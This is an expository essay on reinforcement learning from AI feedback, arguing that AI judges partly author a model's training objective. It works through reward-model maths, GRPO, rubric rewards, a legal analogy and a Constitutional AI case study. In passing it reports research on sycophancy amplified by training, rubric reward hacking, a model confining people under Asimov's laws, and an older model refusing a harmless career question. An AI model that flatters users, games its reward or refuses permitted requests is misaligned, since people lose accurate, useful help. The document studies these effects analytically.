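# AI feedback and AI judges as partial authors of a model's training objective

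## How an AI judge comes to set the reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a family of methods that train a language model on another AI system's judgments of its answers. The second system may pick the better of two answers, apply written principles, or mark an answer against a checklist. Its verdicts become the reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people do the judging, and keeps most of its training procedure. The name dates to Constitutional AI, a 2022 study by the company Anthropic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the approach as now a default.

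A language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. A base model does little except continue text. Lambert shows this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it correctly, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, called post-training, answers in two sentences and stops. Reward-based training is a central part of post-training.

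In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Training shifts probability towards answers with high rewards, so the source of the rewards strongly affects what the model learns.

### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF uses comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, gives a real example. A person asked two models who the South African president was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

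The label records which answer won but not why. Here the winning answer was more up to date, more cautious and longer, and a single label cannot show which of these qualities mattered. People also label the same comparison differently. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, collected agreement rates from two early RLHF projects, in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

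Developers then fit a reward model to the labels. They take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that produces words, and put in its place a small layer that produces one number. The usual assumption about how the numbers relate to the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

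Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the score the reward model gives. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means the higher-scoring answer should win about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

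The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the model already scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points lower. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

The reward model is built to score answers that no person has looked at. So even in ordinary human-feedback training, the reward comes directly from an AI model. People supply the examples, and a neural network generalizes from them to other answers.

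### What training does with the reward

Simply telling the policy to earn as much reward as possible goes badly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy under such an instruction puts all its probability on the one highest-scoring text, and that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. When the reward model is imperfect there is a second trouble, since the policy can drift into regions where the scores are wrong and high. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the full objective becomes

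$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

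In words, the trained probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by the exponential of β times its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to one. β stands for optimisation pressure: how strongly training pushes the policy towards high reward and away from its starting point. (Lambert and Korbak and colleagues write β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of the β here. The two conventions are easy to mix up.)

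Suppose the starting policy gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rare answer's reward is one point higher. The rare answer's probability rises to 23% at β = 1, 69% at β = 3, and 94% at β = 5, though its quality and score stay the same. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero for any β, because its new probability is a multiple of its starting one.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence, so choosing the reward amounts to choosing what counts as evidence. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when training makes a trait more common. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any measurable feature of an answer. The feature becomes more frequent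 on a prompt exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting policy's answers. For a yes-or-no feature, the size of the shift also scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the feature's starting frequency, so training has little to build on if the starting policy almost never shows the feature. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization pressure amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create one. Real training runs only approach the ideal end point that the formula describes, but the formula does show which way training moves the policy.

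The quantity that training optimises, in this case average reward minus the penalty, is the base objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term to distinguish this quantity from the mesa-objective, the goal a trained model may end up pursuing. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. The agent may learn to head for doors or for red things, and its training record would look the same either way. An AI that helps to set the base objective therefore helps to set what training selects for, but this does not by itself determine what goal, if any, the trained model acquires.

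### Scoring within a group

Much recent training uses a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer gets a reward, and the method converts the rewards into relative ones:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive relative score $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, again with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Four answers with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 have relative scores of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Lowering every reward by 0.2 leaves these scores unchanged, so a source that scores every answer higher or lower by the same amount has the same effect on training.

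Rewards of 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 also give 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Because the calculation divides by the group's spread, small gaps produce as strong a signal as large ones when they are the only gaps in the group. Lambert discusses this as a known bias towards prompts whose answers score nearly alike, and describes a variant that drops the division. If all the answers tie, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Under GRPO, the policy therefore learns from the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, including small ones that a person might attribute to chance.

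### Where an AI can enter

A judge here is a language model whose comparisons or scores go into the reward for a policy. In the simplest form, a developer writes a prompt for the judge. Lambert reproduces a well-known one, with instructions to judge two answers impartially on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, and to ignore their order and length. An AI can also shape training without being a judge in this sense, and its earliest chance to do so comes before any judging starts.

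Developers build a reward model from a language model, and no set of labels is large enough to determine how it should score every answer. Where the labels leave a score undetermined, it depends on what the language model had already learned, which is stored in the reward model's starting weights. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines this effect.

An AI can also help to write the criteria. Two common kinds of written criteria are constitutions and rubrics. A constitution is a text of principles, written by people, that a model is told to apply when it criticises, revises or ranks answers. Lambert mentions a reward model that generates its own principles for each prompt before scoring. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for a single prompt or task. One of Lambert's examples is a rubric for a prompt that requests five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition.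 It requires that the answer names exactly five artifacts and that it "conveys a sense of intrigue and mystery". Almost any competent judge will give the same verdict on the first criterion, while the verdict on the second depends much more on the judge.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the judge's verdicts become a reward. The judge says yes or no to whether a response meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the desirable criteria the response meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the sum of all the weights, so it lies between 0 and 1. For example, if two desirable criteria have weights 5 and 3 and an undesirable one has weight 2, a response that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third scores 0.7. If the judge had said yes to the second, the response would score 1. One borderline verdict can therefore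 easily decide which response in a GRPO group gets the highest reward.

People write some rubrics, and language models write many of the others. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question from a reference answer, because rubrics written by human experts were scarce. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models propose criteria independently, then merges them. In that system, a program checks any criterion that can be compared with a known target, and the AI judge scores only those that need language understanding.

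A model can also criticise and rewrite answers. In the first half of Constitutional AI, a model repeatedly revises an answer using principles from the constitution, and developers then train the model to imitate the final versions. This affects the starting probability in the formula above rather than the reward, and changing the judge in the later reinforcement-learning stage would not undo its effect on what the model learns.

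RLAIF got its name from using AI models to label preferences. Developers show a model a prompt, a principle and two answers marked A and B, and its choice becomes the preference label. Early versions compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters "A" and "B"; newer ones usually have it write out its reasoning first. The rest of the process is the same as in RLHF, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Much of the appeal is price. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more and one from a leading AI model under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Disagreements among many annotators partly cancel out, but the reward model learns a single judge's consistent bias as if it were part of what makes an answer good.

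Lastly, the judge can score the policy's answers directly during training, with no reward model in between. Researchers at Google have tested this set-up against the labelling route. In a small but complete example, *Autorubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The prompts were 402 demanding instructions, each with about seven expert-written criteria, and the policy wrote its answers in groups of eight. Judging cost about $12 for fifty training steps. The largest gains came on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria on content and factual accuracy remained unmet. *Autorubric* also used a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, to grade fresh answers from before and after training. Those grades also showed improvement, but the paper calls the check inconclusive because both the answers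 and the judge had changed.

Such checks are rare. *Judging the Judges* (2026), reviewing work on rubric rewards, finds that researchers have put nearly all their effort into better rubrics and have treated the judge as a "fixed implementation detail", usually a single model. When Hubinger and colleagues drew their contrast in 2019, they assumed that programmers specify the base objective directly. That description fits less well when the reward for an answer depends on how another model interprets the word "mystery". Is the judge then a partial author of the objective, alongside the people who wrote the principles and picked the judge? How much of the judge, including its habits and gaps, passes through the penalty and the group scoring into the trained model?

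## When a judge counts as an author of the objective

Two AI judges given the museum rubric may disagree about whether an answer has "a sense of intrigue and mystery." One of them may be wrong, in which case it has misread an objective that already existed. But if the phrase allows both verdicts, each judge has settled something the rubric's writer left open, and has therefore supplied part of the objective.

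### Instrument or co-author

On the instrument view, the judge measures how well answers meet criteria that people wrote, and any departure from those criteria is an error. Statisticians tend to see preference labels this way. Liu, Shi and Sun assume that every answer has a reward that can't be observed directly, and that each label is noisy evidence about it. Replacing the human labeller with an AI doesn't change this assumption. On this view, a biased judge is like a thermometer that reads two degrees high. Its errors don't change what it is meant to measure, and the remedy is to recalibrate or replace it.

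This fits some criteria very well. If the museum rubric asks for five artifacts and a judge miscounts them, the judge has made a mistake.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that general principles rarely determine how they apply to a particular case. Even a clear principle can leave open which features of the case matter, how broadly to read the principle there, and how much it weighs against other principles. A judge has to settle these points before reaching a verdict. On this co-author view, a judge that applies an open-ended text adds to what training rewards, even if it applies the text well.

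For example, in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it was an elevator robot bound by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The robot had heard that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed not to know this asked for the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement risked more harm than good. The First Law does not determine whether infection or confinement is the harm to prevent, so the outcome depended on how GPT-4 weighed the two.

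Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how often a written text leaves the choice open like this, using two public collections of human preference labels about safety. They took 21 principles from an Anthropic public-consultation project and asked GPT-4o, for each principle separately, which of two answers followed it better, or whether neither did. In 15 to 20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, the principles either agreed or had no bearing on the choice, and in the latter case the annotator still had to decide. These figures depend on how GPT-4o read the principles, and another model might sort the pairs differently.

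Writing more principles doesn't obviously help. Buyl and colleagues point out that a longer list leaves fewer cases without guidance but is likely to create more conflicts, while narrower principles conflict less often but may cover fewer cases.

They also compared how annotators resolved the conflicts. The people who had labelled one of the collections sided most often with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly prioritised supporting democracy, human rights and non-Western views. The difference is suggestive, but the people had not worked from the list of 21 principles, so it does not show how people and models differ when applying the same list.

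### The comparison with courts

Lawyers have long debated whether judges find the law or make it. Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that legal theory and AI alignment face the same problem of using language written now to govern decisions in situations nobody foresaw.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gives the most useful version here. He thought that general terms have a core of clear meaning and a vague fringe, which he called open texture. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a toy car. In the core, a court resembles the scorer of a game, who applies the scoring rule without making it. At the fringe, in the words Caputo quotes, it makes "a fresh choice between open alternatives". On Hart's account, then, a court is an instrument in some cases and a co-author in others. The same seems true of an AI judge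 applying a rubric. The judge acts as a scorer when it counts artifacts and has much more freedom when it looks for mystery.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, compared the law to a chain novel, in which each judge adds a chapter to a story that others began. The new chapter has to fit the earlier ones and show the whole in its best light, so a co-author can still get things wrong by contradicting the story. Likewise, being a co-author of the objective doesn't make every verdict by an AI judge correct. A judge that rewards rudeness under a principle of politeness has failed to apply the principle, even though the meaning of "politeness" is open in borderline cases.

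Anthropic researchers have noticed the problem too. They experimented with replacing a detailed constitution with a single principle about what is good for humanity. In a passage that Caputo quotes, they warn that this "simply leaves the interpretation" to the AI systems, and that the interpretation presumably depends on the pretraining data.

The comparison with courts is weaker for the safeguards around a decision. Courts follow precedent, so a reading adopted in one case limits the next. Some laws outrank others, which settles certain conflicts in advance. Agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations, and courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness. He et al. find few equivalents of these safeguards in AI training. Caputo adds that when Congress objects to a court's reading of a statute, it can pass a new law, which the courts then work from. An AI judge may write out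 its reasoning, but only the verdict goes into the reward, and its next verdict need not be consistent with the last.

Scale matters as well. Buyl and colleagues contrast the court, which makes a few weighty decisions slowly, with the annotator, who makes countless small ones that nobody reviews. Each small decision hardly matters alone, but together they can determine what "helpful" means for a model that millions of people use.

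Caputo mostly likens the finished model to a judge, whereas he and colleagues liken the model that criticises and compares answers to a court, and treat the training that follows as enforcement. The second analogy fits RLAIF better, since the policy being trained may never see the principles and learns only from scores. Joe Carlsmith, who helped to write the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, made a related point in a talk at Yale Law School, speaking for himself (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*). He says that the more important use of a constitution is in creating and grading training data, and that the trained model's relationship to it need not be especially law-like. He suggests thinking of the document as a guide to raising the model.

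The law therefore supports the claim that applying a general text adds content to it, but it gives no reason to trust what an AI judge adds. People tolerate discretion in courts partly because others can see and reverse it, and there are almost no comparable checks on AI judges.

### The replacement test

If the written criteria alone determine the reward, swapping one competent judge for another should change the scores only by chance. If how a judge applies the criteria also affects the reward, a swap should change the scores systematically, and perhaps the trained model too.

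One way to test whether a judge counts as an author of the objective is to change only the judge and see whether the reward changes and whether the trained model changes. The written text, the prompts and the learner (the starting policy, training method and optimisation pressure) stay the same. The judge's contribution is the part of the reward that would change if another judge applied the same text to the same answers.

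He and colleagues ran the half of this test that concerns verdicts. They rewrote 56 principles from Claude's constitution as rules, such as a rule that a response must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models (two Qwen models from Alibaba, two Gemma models from Google and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) then judged whether responses in real conversations complied. At least one model dissented in more than half of the cases on 20 of the 56 rules, and in more than 85% of cases on two of them, one about equality and protection against discrimination and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit.

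Counting one dissenter in five as disagreement is a low bar, and these are mid-sized open models that today's best judges may well outperform. Some of the disagreement probably also comes from rules that have little to do with the conversation. For example, it is hard to say whether an ordinary answer to an ordinary question shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The result is still a problem for the instrument view, because it's not clear what the correct reading would be in such a case.

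The same experiment shows how people can take back some of the judges' contribution. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions on how to interpret a rule, adapted from principles that courts use, and gave them to the judges for the five most disputed rules. One told the judge to read the rule narrowly and another to read it broadly. Judges without an instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules. Many instructions helped with a rule about not making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

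Swapping judges can only reveal how they differ. All five models in this study tended to read the rules broadly when they had no instructions, so swapping one for another would show some variation in the strength of that tendency but not the tendency itself. Models trained on similar text, and sometimes on one another's outputs, may share many such tendencies. The replacement test therefore gives something like a lower bound on what judges contribute to the reward.

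The two halves of the test can give different results. If judges disagree mostly about answers the policy almost never writes, swapping them makes little difference to training. Judges may also agree on every answer in a fixed test set and still train different policies, because training moves the policy towards answers that were rare in that set. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about attempts to remove a bias from a reward. No score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the auditor knows the true reward. Razeghi reaches a similar conclusion about interpretation, arguing that a system's way of applying its principles shows up in the answers it generates, which a fixed set of pairs does not sample. Testing judges on stored answers takes little compute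 and is worth doing, but a full replacement test has to train the policy, as other researchers have done. It needs more than one training run under each judge, since two runs with the same judge will differ somewhat by chance.

### Splitting the reward

To work out what a judge's tendencies do in training, it helps to divide its score into three parts:

$$r_{\text{judge}}(x,y) = r_{\text{intended}}(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

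The first part is the reward the answer deserves under the criteria as their writers meant them. The second, $b$, is judge bias, a systematic tendency to score some answers higher for reasons not in the written criteria. The third, $\varepsilon$, is random noise that varies each time the judge scores the answer and averages out to zero.

Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain for human raters in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Independent errors that centre on the right answer shrink as labels accumulate, so with a hundred times as many labels, the average error falls to about a tenth. A persistent lean in one direction stays the same size however many labels there are. Asking one AI judge for more labels therefore doesn't reduce its bias, which is why some methods add a small number of human labels to estimate the bias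 separately.

A bias that is the same for every answer has no effect under the penalised objective, as under GRPO. If the judge adds 0.5 to the score of every answer to a prompt, each answer's weight in the formula for the trained policy gains a factor of $e^{0.5\beta}$. $Z(x)$, the sum of the weights, gains the same factor, so the two cancel.

A bias that favours some answers over others has a different effect. In this example, three answers each start with a probability of one third. A and B are equally good and deserve a reward of 1, while C deserves 0. The judge favours length, so it gives B, which is long, 1.5. The table shows the trained probabilities under the intended reward and under the judge's.

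| Answer | Intended reward | Judge's reward | β = 2, intended | β = 2, judge | β = 4, intended | β = 4, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 46.8% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 11.9% |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 46.8% | 70.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 6.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The judge's column at β = 2 comes from three weights, which are $e^{2}$ (about 7.39) for A, $e^{3}$ (about 20.09) for B, and $e^{0}$ (1) for C. They add up to 28.47, so B's probability is 70.5%. The judge scored A correctly, but A still loses almost half its probability because B's probability has risen and the three must add up to one.

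The judge's bias is the same at β = 4 as at β = 2, but B is now more than seven times as likely as A, up from 2.7 times. In general, a bonus of $\delta$ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer against an equally good one by $e^{\beta\delta}$, so a preference too slight to notice in a sample of verdicts can dominate the model's answers when β is large.

The same thing happens within a single GRPO step. If the policy writes these three answers as a group, the intended rewards give relative scores of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, while the judge's rewards give 0.27, 1.07 and −1.34. With the judge's rewards, the update pushes B up about four times as hard as A, though the intended rewards score them equally.

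In this example the bias changes the order of the answers by breaking a tie, but a bias can matter without changing the order. Lamparth and colleagues stress that two rewards can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. Suppose two equally probable answers deserve scores of 1 and 0. At β = 2, training on those scores gives the better answer 88% of the probability. A judge that scores them 1.5 and 0 gives it 95%, and one that scores them 0.5 and 0 gives it only 73%, though the ranking is the same in all three cases. Doubling every score has exactly the same effect as doubling β, so the spread of a judge's scores also determines how strongly training favors high-scoring answers (unless, as in GRPO, the method rescales them). Checking how often two judges pick the same winner would miss these differences.

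Shapira and colleagues show that more pressure can reverse the direction of an effect, because high β gives enormous weight to the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose half of a policy's answers flatter the user. The judge gives one in ten of these a score of 2 and the rest 0, and it gives every plain answer 0.5. Flattery scores worse on average, 0.2 against 0.5, and at β = 0.5 training reduces it slightly, from 50% to 48% of answers. At β = 3, flattery rises to 90%. Someone who looked only at the judge's average scores would conclude that it discourages flattery.

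A judge can also distort the reward through a blind spot, which is a difference between answers that matters to people but that the judge doesn't detect. If C in the table is worse because of a factual error the judge can't detect, C gets a score of 1, like A. Without the length bonus, all three answers then stay at one third under any amount of pressure.

This arithmetic assumes there is an intended reward to subtract, which the co-author view disputes for open-ended criteria. If the rubric asks for a thorough answer, the extra half point for B could be a bias towards length or a reasonable reading of "thorough". The labels can't settle which, because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, many different rewards fit the same preference data, whatever the sample size, so a feature that is irrelevant to quality can look just like one that matters. Somebody has to decide what the word was supposed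 to mean. B ends up at 70.5% whether or not the rubric's writers had a definite meaning in mind. If they did, the subtraction works and the judge's departures are errors. If they didn't, the judge fills a gap in $r_{\text{intended}}$, and only the judge's contribution, the change from one judge to another, can still be measured.

### Objections

There is good evidence that human raters are biased too, so one could object that AI judges introduce nothing new. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identified raters who had scored the same or very similar material more than once. One rater gave an exchange of "Hello" and a stock greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 for harmfulness and a similar request in different words at 0. Survey researchers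 have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues think many preference labels are answers of this kind.

The errors also don't simply cancel out. The less consistent raters judged content to be less harmful, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This complicates Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters who work under the same stressful conditions may also drift in the same direction, but they have no data on this yet.

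So human raters are partial authors as well, which makes the claim about AI judges less unusual but does not refute it. The main difference is that with an AI judge, one set of tendencies goes into every label. Caputo notes that this consistency makes the judge easier to predict, but that the less common meanings of a principle may drop out. An AI judge is also much easier to test. The replacement test requires roughly that the labelling be repeated with the same instructions and a different judge. That can be done for a few dollars with AI judges, but not with a wholly different population of human raters.

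Another objection is that people chose the judge and can replace it, so the objective remains theirs. Buyl and colleagues agree that developers who select or design annotators also exercise discretion. When OpenAI hired human labellers for one early project, one of its four criteria was agreement with its own researchers, and a developer can pick an AI judge the same way.

This is a good argument that the people who installed a judge should answer for it if the judge's tastes end up in a product, even if the judge counts as an author. But it doesn't show that the content of the objective came from them. A developer who checks a judge on a few hundred answers has approved only its verdicts on those answers, and the judge goes on to score perhaps millions more. Replacing the judge substitutes another model's interpretations for the first one's. The power to replace a judge would matter more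 if developers regularly swapped judges to see what difference it makes, but *Judging the Judges* found that research on rubric rewards mostly treats the judge as fixed. Congress can overrule a court because the court publishes its decisions, but a developer who has never compared two judges doesn't know which of its judge's choices to overrule.

The last objection is that a judge could write half the objective without writing any of the model's goals. In the 2022 post "Reward is not the optimization target", the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained system need not pursue the reward that shaped it, because reward is a training signal that strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded behaviour.

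That is correct, and it limits the claim to the answers that training made more probable. As in the maze where every door was red, the reward does not determine the model's goal. A judge that favours length may produce a policy that writes long answers because it has learned to add caveats, give more examples or repeat itself, and none of these habits amounts to wanting length. The replacement test compares what the trained models write, which researchers can measure without knowing what goals the models have, if any. If swapping judges changes the model's answers, that is good evidence that the judge shaped its behaviour but only weak evidence about its goals, because many different goals would produce the same answers.

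## Constitutional AI: what people wrote and what the model decided

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) remains the best-documented example of RLAIF. It lists all the principles used, gives the amount of training data and describes what went wrong, so for most steps a reader can work out which decisions people made and which they left to a model.

Constitutional AI was meant to produce a helpful assistant that avoids harm, without using any human labels about what is harmful. One motive was transparency, since anyone can read two pages of principles, but nobody can read the tens of thousands of preference labels used in RLHF and summarize what they add up to. The principles make training more transparent to the extent that they determine the labels.

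### Critique and revision

The procedure starts with a model Anthropic had trained on human feedback about helpfulness alone, so it would comply with requests it should have refused. The largest version had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 red-team prompts, which are meant to provoke a harmful answer. Crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) wrote 42,496 of them. A pretrained model that had been shown some examples wrote the other 140,335, more than three quarters of the total.

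In the paper's main example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack. The developers' script then adds an instruction to identify ways the answer is harmful, unethical, dangerous, illegal and so on. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without any such content, and the model now advises strongly against hacking and mentions possible legal trouble. The resulting training example contains the original question and the revised answer but not the critique.

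Each prompt goes through four rounds of critique and revision. In each round, the script randomly draws one of 16 principles, each with one instruction for the critique and another for the revision. Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model to imitate the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

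The random draw can have odd effects. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls that answer perfect, and the third calls for stronger condemnation. The fourth objects that frank talk of illegality "may be too intense for young children", and the final revision no longer mentions the law. One of the 16 principles concerns whether an answer suits young children, and the script had presumably drawn it for that critique, since nothing in the conversation suggests that a child was asking. People wrote that principle, but the model decided that applying it meant leaving out the law.

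Bai and colleagues read samples from the largest model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. Asking for a revision without a critique gave worse results with small models but made no noticeable difference with large ones. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because the critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent, which seems somewhat at odds with finding them inaccurate. Some of the overstatement probably comes from how people wrote the critique instructions. Several assume the answer has a fault, and one asks for the strongest argument that the answer was in some way harmful.

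Changing the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were, as scored by a reward model trained on human labels. If a few principles about harm work as well as sixteen, the model must already have a fairly full idea of harm, which the principles mostly prompt it to use.

If the model decides part of what the revisions say, a different model should produce different revisions from the same instructions. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, gave one set of critique and revision instructions to four small open models, after removing the models' tendency to refuse. On 90 harmful prompts, two models built on Meta's Llama cut harmful content the most. Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques even suggested improvements to the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified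 the problem but added a warning and left the harmful content in.

The experiment is flawed because removing the refusals damaged some models more than others. Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgment fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, so the damage may explain part of its failure. Chacón Menke and Tan also did not train any models on the revisions.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, used the procedure to train Llama 3 8B, with OpenAI's GPT-4o labelling the preferences in the later stage. The share of attacks that produced a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%. But the trained model also began ending its answers by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang attributed this to repeated emojis in the model's own revisions, although none of the principles included an instruction to use emojis. The explanation is plausible, but Zhang did not test it by retraining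 on cleaned data.

### Labels from the judge

The second stage produces the reward. The model trained on the revisions writes two answers to each red-team prompt. A judge, usually a plain pretrained model, compares them under one principle drawn at random from a second set of 16, and its probabilities for the two answers become the label. If the judge gives one answer 80%, the label is 80%, so the training data keeps some of the judge's uncertainty.

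The principles in this set leave a lot to the judge. Under one, the judge picks the most helpful, honest and harmless response. Under another, it picks the response that sounds most like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. For the request about the neighbour's wifi, the judge has to decide for itself what either man might say.

Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness. They trained one reward model on 135,296 human comparisons and the judge's 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, then trained the policy against that reward model.

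| Training material | By people | By a model |
|---|---|---|
| Principles, both stages | 32 | 0 |
| Red-team prompts | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Revised answers | 0 | 731,324 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0 | 182,831 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | 0 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 965,442 |

Counting items understates people's share, since each principle in the second set governed about 11,400 labels on average. Still, people made none of the individual decisions about which answer was less harmful. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that RLHF distils human preferences into a reward model, while their own method distils "LM [language model] interpretations of a set of principles". This description is very close to the view of the judge as a co-author.

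Anthropic's researchers checked beforehand that a model could judge answers. They wrote 438 pairs of answers, decided which was better in each, and used the pairs to compare language models with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The largest language models came close to the reward models, especially when they reasoned step by step before choosing. The model was therefore judged by its agreement with the researchers on those pairs.

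### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers compared the finished models by chatting with two at a time and picking the better answer to each message. Bai and colleagues turned 10,274 of these choices about helpfulness and 8,135 about harmlessness into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The model trained on AI labels scored as less harmful than the one trained on human labels about harm, both overall and at any given level of helpfulness.

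The model trained on AI labels also refused less. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the model trained on human labels replied that it was unable to respond. The model trained on AI labels recommended any career that suited her skills and interests, such as engineering, medicine or law.

This is a good result for the method, but it doesn't show that the AI judged harm better than people would have. The human labels dated from a period when Anthropic asked workers only to choose the more harmless answer, which tended to reward flat refusals. For the new tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer the answer that engaged with the question if both were equally harmless. The older approach was therefore tested on a different standard from the one used in training, while the new principles came from researchers who already wanted fewer evasive answers. A fair comparison would give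 people and models the same instructions, and researchers at Google later ran one closer to that.

### Over-training and its repairs

When Bai and colleagues trained the model for too long, it became overly harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-team prompts. One user asked whether white people are superior to other races. The model firmly rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

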